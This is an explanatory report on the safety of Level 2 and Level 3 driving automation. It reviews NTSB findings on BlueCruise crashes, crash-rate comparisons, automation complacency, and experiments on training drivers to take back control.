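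Better monitoring would have detected how long the San Antonio driver looked away from the road. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, gives top marks only to systems that detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver exceeded that limit, but another alert might not have saved him, because he had gone back to the screen after the earlier ones.

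Automatic braking could have helped more. The NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had braked at 1 g from 146 feet away, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. In one study of crash data, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was 76 per cent at the higher speed and below 1 per cent at the lower. The US rule due in 2029 would require the system to activate at such speeds, but it does not specify how much a car travelling above 62 mph must slow.

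Ford told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is consistent with the reconstruction but not very reassuring, because it means a working system drove into stationary cars. Reuters reported that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

### Crash rates with Level 2

Two crashes cannot show whether Level 2 makes driving safer or more dangerous overall. Researchers need crash rates to judge that, and the available figures are poor.

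The most careful comparison that the NTSB cites is a 2024 study by Cicchino for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Cicchino compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality, Cicchino found that the cars with Level 2 did not crash less often. The study covered model years 2013 to 2019, so it provides little evidence about newer hands-free systems. It also did not account for how often owners switched the system on.

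In *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer*, Funk (2026) describes the systems as convenient but without a safety benefit. Cicchino's result supports this for older cars, but not the stronger claim that Level 2 automation causes more crashes.

Tesla's own figures look far more favourable. Fortune (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2025 the company counted one crash per 6.36 million miles with its Autopilot technology in use. Without it, there was about one crash per 963,000 miles, a rate more than six times as high. But people tend to use such systems on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

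An invented example shows how much the mix of roads could matter. Suppose automation has no effect on safety, and cars crash once per 5 million miles on motorways and once per 800,000 miles on other roads. If 95 per cent of automated miles but only 20 per cent of manual miles are on motorways, drivers will have about one crash per 4 million miles with automation and one per 960,000 without. Automation would seem to prevent about three quarters of crashes even though it had no effect. The real mix of roads may differ, but Tesla's comparison cannot establish a benefit unless it accounts for road type.

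Federal crash reports do not settle the question either. Carmakers must tell NHTSA about serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total, and Ford reported 35. Most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars sent automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum. The NTSB concludes that the database misses many crashes. It also lacks the miles driven with each system, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it.

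### Complacency in the news

The idea that better automation makes drivers more careless reached a wide audience in September 2026. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* attributes the warning about "automation complacency" to a New York Times report of 22 September. The NTSB had already used the phrase in a 2020 recommendation, and it traces research on complacency back to a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh.

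The news coverage relies heavily on individual stories. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, Krikorian (2026) uses his own crash to argue that a nearly perfect system makes people less vigilant. Carscoops describes the crash of Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, who had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years. He bent down to pick up his phone, and his car veered into oncoming traffic.

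Shanahan's case differs from the BlueCruise crashes because the automation was off. Years of use may have made looking away feel normal, but his immediate mistake was thinking the automation was on. A clearer display might have prevented that mistake. Greater skill at emergency braking could not have helped him while he was reaching for his phone.

In a survey of over 1,000 transport specialists, 30 per cent named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems (Claims Journal, *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds*, 2026). Surveys like this add little because they collect opinions rather than crash data, and Brembo, a brake manufacturer, paid for this one.

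Studies of how people behave in these cars provide stronger support. The NTSB cites several in which drivers handled phones and screens more, or looked away for longer, when a Level 2 system was on. In one, by Reagan and colleagues (2025), drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a newer system that could steer for longer without interruption than with an older one from the same carmaker.

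Even so, a better system is not necessarily more dangerous. The number of failures that nobody catches is

failures per mile × share of failures that the driver misses

Suppose a system fails every 100 miles and the driver misses one failure in 1,000, or one every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable but the driver now misses one failure in 50, the driver will miss one every 50,000 miles, which doubles the danger. The danger halves if the driver misses only one in 200, because that is one every 200,000 miles. Reagan and colleagues' result suggests that drivers pay less attention as systems improve. To know whether attention falls fast enough to cancel the benefit, researchers would need to measure how often each generation of a system fails and how often drivers catch the failures.

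## Teaching drivers to take over

Airlines retrained their pilots when they automated the cockpit, but most people who buy a car with Level 2 automation learn to use it by trial and error or from a brochure. Few get any instruction from the dealer. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether a lesson would make drivers better at taking back control. The results so far are encouraging for takeovers that the car prompts, but researchers have learned little about silent failures, when the driver has to notice the problem without a warning.

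### What drivers should be told

Airlines at first tried to explain cockpit automation in the manual. Boeing's 1970 manual for the 727-200 had 342 pages, and a typical manual for the 757 in 1983 had 1,500. Pilots still misunderstood what the automation was about to do, and some crashed as a result. Airlines then began to teach pilots how the automation works, how it affects their attention and how it changes the job.

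In 2019 two researchers with long experience of cockpit automation proposed that drivers should learn the same kinds of things as pilots, and drew up a minimum list. Drivers should know, for example, how to tell which functions are on, and that a splash of mud can disable a radar sensor. They should know that attention drops after 15 or 20 minutes of watching, and that people overestimate how well they can take over. They should also decide before a trip when they will use the automation, and leave it off when drowsy because automation reduces attention further.

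The list also covers the situation on the Swedish test track, where the car ahead swerves to avoid a stationary object and the automation will probably fail. But knowing about a limit may not be enough to prevent a crash. Sixty of the Swedish drivers had watched a video of the car failing to detect an obstacle, and 16 of them still hit one.

The evidence from aviation is weaker than it looks. Airline crash rates fell in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as this kind of training spread, and the two researchers attribute much of the drop to it. But airliners also got better terrain warnings in those years, and pilots used simulators to practise what they had learned. A driver who only hears the list doesn't get that practice.

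### Five minutes of explanation

An experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute tested how a short explanation affects drivers' ability to take over. Fifty-five drivers who had never used Level 2 automation heard one of three briefings, each about five minutes long. One gave only the minimum found in a typical manual, another explained how the system senses the road, and the third focused on the system's limits. After a short practice drive, each driver supervised a simulated Level 2 car on a motorway for 15 minutes. The vehicle ahead then braked harder than the automation could, and an alert prompted the driver to take over.

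The drivers rated their trust in the system from 0 to 100 at four points.

| Briefing | Trust at the start | After the briefing | After the practice drive | After the emergency | Median takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 59 | 60 | 69 | 68 | 2.7 s |
| How the system works | 51 | 56 | 68 | 64 | 2.1 s |
| What its limits are | 52 | 58 | 70 | 72 | 2.8 s |

The practice drive raised trust more than any of the briefings, and trust developed similarly in all three groups. Even drivers who had just heard about the system's limits trusted it more after a few uneventful minutes. Drivers whose trust grew most also tended to report more mind-wandering, though the correlation was weak (0.30).

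Drivers who had learned how the system works took over about 0.6 seconds sooner than those who had learned its limits. They had also looked at the car's status display more, which may have helped them understand the request to take over. But neither group differed reliably from the drivers who had been told only the minimum, and with 15 to 20 people in each group, the result needs repeating. The briefing on limits mentioned rain and fog, but the drive took place in good conditions, so some drivers may have concluded that they had nothing to watch for.

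This has an awkward implication for any practice session. If everything goes well, the driver mostly learns that the car can be trusted.

### A manual, a summary and a simulator

In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested training that let drivers see the automation fail. They recruited 36 middle-aged and older people who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance, and divided them into three groups of 12. One group read extracts from owners' manuals. Another read a clear illustrated summary on a tablet. The third used a simulator to drive through eight situations that these systems handle badly, such as a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle, a sharp bend and faded lane markings.

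All three groups learned a good deal. In the researchers' model, a middle-aged woman who read the manual scores 17 per cent on multiple-choice questions about the systems before the lesson and 66 per cent straight afterwards. The score after the lesson was 83 per cent with the summary and 64 per cent with the simulator. Up to a week later, the summary group still scored higher than the manual group, by 76 per cent to 63, but that gap could be chance.

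The simulator therefore did no better than a manual, which is surprising if people learn best by doing. This may be because the test was a written quiz, which favours people who have just read the answers. A quiz also can't show whether someone would brake for a stationary lorry.

Everyone also drove a real car for about 37 minutes, mostly on motorways. Drivers who had read the summary switched the systems on about 1.4 times as often as those who had read the manual. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as safer use, but it could equally mean that these drivers liked the systems more or kept having to restart them. Nobody had to deal with a failure during the drive, so the study measured knowledge and use, not takeovers.

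Drivers may also forget what they have learned about a system's limits. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Beggiato and others on adaptive cruise control, in which people gradually forgot the limits they had read about but never encountered on the road. A driver whose car usually works well may therefore have forgotten what she needs to know when it reaches one of those limits.

### Practising the takeover itself

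The most direct test of takeover practice comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*. They trained 48 new drivers in China, with an average age of 22, who had held a licence for less than a year and had never used driver assistance. Again there were three groups, this time of 16:

- a baseline group, which learned only how to operate the system
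- a group that also discussed real crashes, the system's limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibility
- a group that had the same lessons and then practised takeovers.

The drivers learned to put the other task aside and scan the road and mirrors, then switch off the automation, then keep watching while they chose what to do. They practised this four times in the simulator and heard after each attempt how fast and accurate they had been.

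Everyone then did four takeovers in a simulated Level 3 car while busy with mental arithmetic or a memory task. The car gave them 6 or 10 seconds' notice of roadworks or thick fog.

Drivers who had the lessons took over about 0.8 seconds sooner than the baseline group, whether or not they had also practised. At the road's speed limit of 120 km/h, a car covers 27 metres in that time.

Drivers who had practised did, however, find the takeovers less demanding than either of the other groups did, by about two points on a 20-point scale, and they looked at the mirrors and roadsides more. They also kept about 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than the baseline group, though this improvement is small and the evidence for it is weak. According to the paper's conclusion, they also kept closer to the centre than the group with lessons alone, but the detailed results show no significant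 difference between those two groups.

The training did not change how much people trusted the automation, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it improved their skill instead. But many of the trained drivers may have taken over sooner because they were already watching the road, which would explain the results at least as well. Before the request to take over, the drivers with lessons spent 15 percentage points less of their time looking at the task screen than the baseline group, and those who had also practised spent 23 points less. Watching the road is useful, but a Level 3 car is supposed to let its driver look away, and someone who has owned one for a year may no longer bother to look up.

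Teaching drivers about their responsibility may matter more than teaching them the system's limits. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by DeGuzman and Donmez in which drivers who had learned about their own role took over sooner than drivers who had learned what the system couldn't do. The briefing on limits was also the less useful one in the Japanese study.

### A week of handovers

In an older simulator study, drivers repeated the handover without any lessons. For *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?* (2019), a report for Britain's RAC Foundation, Burnett, Large and Salanitri had 49 experienced drivers make the same half-hour commute in a simulated Level 3 car on five consecutive days. The drivers brought their own phones, books and laptops. On a normal day the car gave them 60 seconds' notice before it returned control. On the fourth day it encountered fog and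 handed over control in an unexpected emergency.

Steering improved over the week. On Monday, drivers drifted up to two metres to the left on average within three seconds of taking over, and ten seconds after the handover they were still about 1.5 metres off centre. By Thursday and Friday they stayed in their lane. The number who had their eyes on the road when control returned rose from 22 to 39. Some of the improvement must have come from practice with the simulator's steering, but there was no group that drove only by hand all week to show how much.

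Other habits got worse during the week. Drivers learned that a minute's notice was more than enough, and the average time they took to put both hands on the wheel rose from 16 seconds on Monday to 20 seconds on Friday. The share of automated time they spent on their own activities also rose, from about 70 per cent to over 80 per cent.

Drivers kept their lane best on Thursday, straight after the emergency handover. Burnett and colleagues suspect that the alarm made them more alert. This is reassuring about steering, but the drivers had no vehicle ahead to avoid, and most only had to hold their lane and slow down. They trusted the car no less on Friday, so the emergency had not made them warier.

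### How far the tests resembled an emergency

Emergency training should still work long after the lesson, when the driver is not at their best and faces a situation they did not expect. None of these experiments tested all three conditions.

| Experiment | Was the test a surprise? | Did it resemble the training? | Time since the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese briefings | Partly: drivers knew the car might ask, but not when | Only the practice drive did | Under 80 minutes |
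| Zhang and colleagues | There was no emergency | Not applicable | Up to a week |
| Wang and colleagues | No, drivers knew which events to expect | Yes, for those who practised | Same session |
| Burnett and colleagues | Yes | Partly: three days of routine handovers | One day |

Pilots who trained with unpredictable problems handled a surprise better than pilots who knew what was coming in training, so a driver who always practises taking over at the same roadworks may learn mainly how to handle roadworks.

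These researchers measured only takeovers in which the car issued a request. Drivers in the Swedish crashes got no such request, and those in the two BlueCruise crashes got only reminders to look at the road. Practice at responding to requests does not obviously help a Level 2 driver, who must notice the need to take over without one. The simulator group in the manual experiment did experience failures without a request, but the researchers never tested them on one.

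A proper trial would train one group of drivers, leave another untrained, wait several months and then surprise everyone once with a silent failure. If 28 per cent of untrained drivers crashed, as on the Swedish track, and the lesson halved that rate, researchers would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

### Where the practice could come from

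**Simulators** are the safest way to practise, and the only practical way to practise for silent failures on a motorway. An instructor can vary the problem and repeat it. But drivers may gain more confidence than skill, as skid courses showed. Sessions in which drivers sometimes fail could reduce that risk, and an instructor could check for overconfidence by asking drivers to predict how well they will do. Access is a bigger obstacle, because few drivers live near a simulator, and fewer still live near one that behaves like their car.

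**Scheduled manual driving** adapts a remedy that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. A driver might switch the automation off for part of every commute, or the car might suggest it. This would mainly preserve skill at steering and anticipating hazards, not emergency braking. No trial has tested whether such a schedule maintains drivers' skills. Average users of automation still do a fair amount of manual driving, so scheduled practice would probably help more for people who automate nearly everything and for new drivers who never built up experience. Practice adds risk where the automation is safer than the driver, so a quiet road in good weather is the sensible choice, although drivers also learn least there.

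**Drills in the car** would reach the most people. On an empty stretch of road, a Level 3 car could ask its driver to take over when nothing was wrong, then tell her whether she had checked the mirrors before steering. Some evidence supports this: in the meta-analysis of takeover times, people were faster if they had already done a takeover, and *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites two on-road studies in which drivers took over faster from one ride to the next.

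False alarms are the main danger of drills. Suppose a car needs its most urgent alarm once a year and also sounds it for a monthly drill. Twelve of every 13 urgent alarms would then be false, and a driver might reasonably finish her message before responding. A drill that uses the ordinary, unhurried request avoids this problem, but it rehearses the easier handover, and the commuters in Burnett's simulator became more leisurely with that kind of practice. Carmakers could announce drills in advance, but that would remove the surprise. A car should never stage a silent failure in traffic, so drills can't prepare Level 2 drivers for silent failures, which have killed people.

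### The case for leaving it to the design

Many people doubt that training will ever reach enough drivers. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2015 J.D. Power report in which buyers spent about an hour at the dealer's choosing a car, another hour negotiating, and half an hour on the delivery. Learning to supervise the automation would have to fit into that half-hour, alongside everything else about the car, and people who rent or borrow a car don't get a delivery session at all.

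Steve Gooding, director of the RAC Foundation, wrote in his foreword to the 2019 report that simply advising drivers to stay awake and alert "is unlikely to be a viable, safe option". The report gives this view some support. Some drivers saw a display that prompted them to check for hazards before they took over, and they checked their mirrors more, even in the emergency, than drivers whose display just told them to take control. The display is available on every trip, and its prompt had a similar effect on mirror checks to the instruction and practice that Wang's drivers received.

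The strongest argument for design is that a prompt appears when the driver needs it, whereas a lesson has to be remembered through months of uneventful driving. Design also reaches someone who has just hired the car at an airport. The NTSB also turned to design rather than training after the BlueCruise crashes.

But design can't solve the whole problem while the driver remains responsible. A prompt works only if the car detects that it needs help. Cameras can make drivers look at the road, but some of the Swedish drivers looked at the obstacle and still waited for the car to act. Until Level 2 cars reliably brake for obstacles ahead, someone has to convince drivers that the car might not brake. Carmakers should improve the car first, because that helps everyone who drives it, and training is worth adding for the problems that design leaves unsolved.

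### What a licence test might examine

A driving test could reach people whom dealers and carmakers miss. To find out what such a test should cover, Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional assessors from CBR, the Dutch licensing authority, in the position of a Level 3 driver. These assessors train future examiners, so they know what good driving should look like.

A hired driver simulated Level 3 automation by driving the car through Dutch traffic jams, while the assessor sat in the back behind a partition with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the view ahead. An experimenter triggered the takeover requests with a hidden keyboard. The assessor responded by pressing two buttons and described their thoughts aloud. The researchers then used an AI language model to sort the transcripts into themes and checked the quotations against the recordings.

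From these themes they derived four things that an examiner could look for in a candidate:

- checking the mirrors, blind spots and road ahead before steering or braking
- looking for the reason for the request, because an obstacle calls for a different response from the end of a permitted zone
- taking over without a request when the car is holding up traffic or leaving awkward gaps
- confirming whether the car or the driver is now in control.

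Checking before acting is the most valuable of these, because a driver who takes control at once gives up the rest of the ten seconds she has. An examiner could easily see whether she looked first. Taking over to keep traffic moving is more debatable as a safety requirement, because it adds an unnecessary handover.

The assessors hardly ever relaxed, and kept watching the traffic although the instructions allowed them to look away. One put this down to his profession. Requests to take over also came about once every seven minutes, some of them at random, which left little reason to start reading a book. The study therefore describes how experts think a takeover should go rather than how owners will behave. Because the controls were dummies, it couldn't measure how well anyone drove after taking over.

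Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that drivers should prove they can actively supervise an automated system before they are allowed to use one that lets them disengage, much as pilots must master manual flight before they train on advanced autopilots. This order makes sense for new drivers, who might otherwise never learn to read traffic. But a Dutch driving exam lasts about 30 minutes, which is too short to show whether a candidate can stay attentive through an hour of automation. A new test would also miss everyone who already has a licence, unless they had to requalify. The researchers suggest that drivers may need periodic refreshers, though they did not test any.

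### Whether any country requires it

No country appears to require ordinary drivers to practise takeovers before they use a Level 2 or Level 3 car. According to Wang and colleagues, no widely agreed standards exist for training users of driving automation. In the United States, the association of state licensing authorities recommends adding the subject to driver education, and NHTSA's guidance encourages consumer education. Britain's Department for Transport has mentioned demonstrations when a car is sold and training modules in the car.

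China has gone furthest, though its rules are aimed at carmakers. In 2025 its Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines calling on carmakers to run training programmes for users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. A mandatory national standard for Level 2 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) lists user training among the things the standard regulates, and Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* describes the purpose as proper collaboration between the driver and the system. The standard for Levels 3 and 4 covers notices to users, but TechNode does not list training among its subjects.

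Drivers' own duties could still change. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that legislators published a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law in August 2026, with nine articles on automated vehicles. For now, the effect of the Level 2 standard will depend on what carmakers have to provide. A video before the first drive would probably teach owners some of the system's limits, but the experiments give little reason to expect that owners would still act on what they learned a year later.
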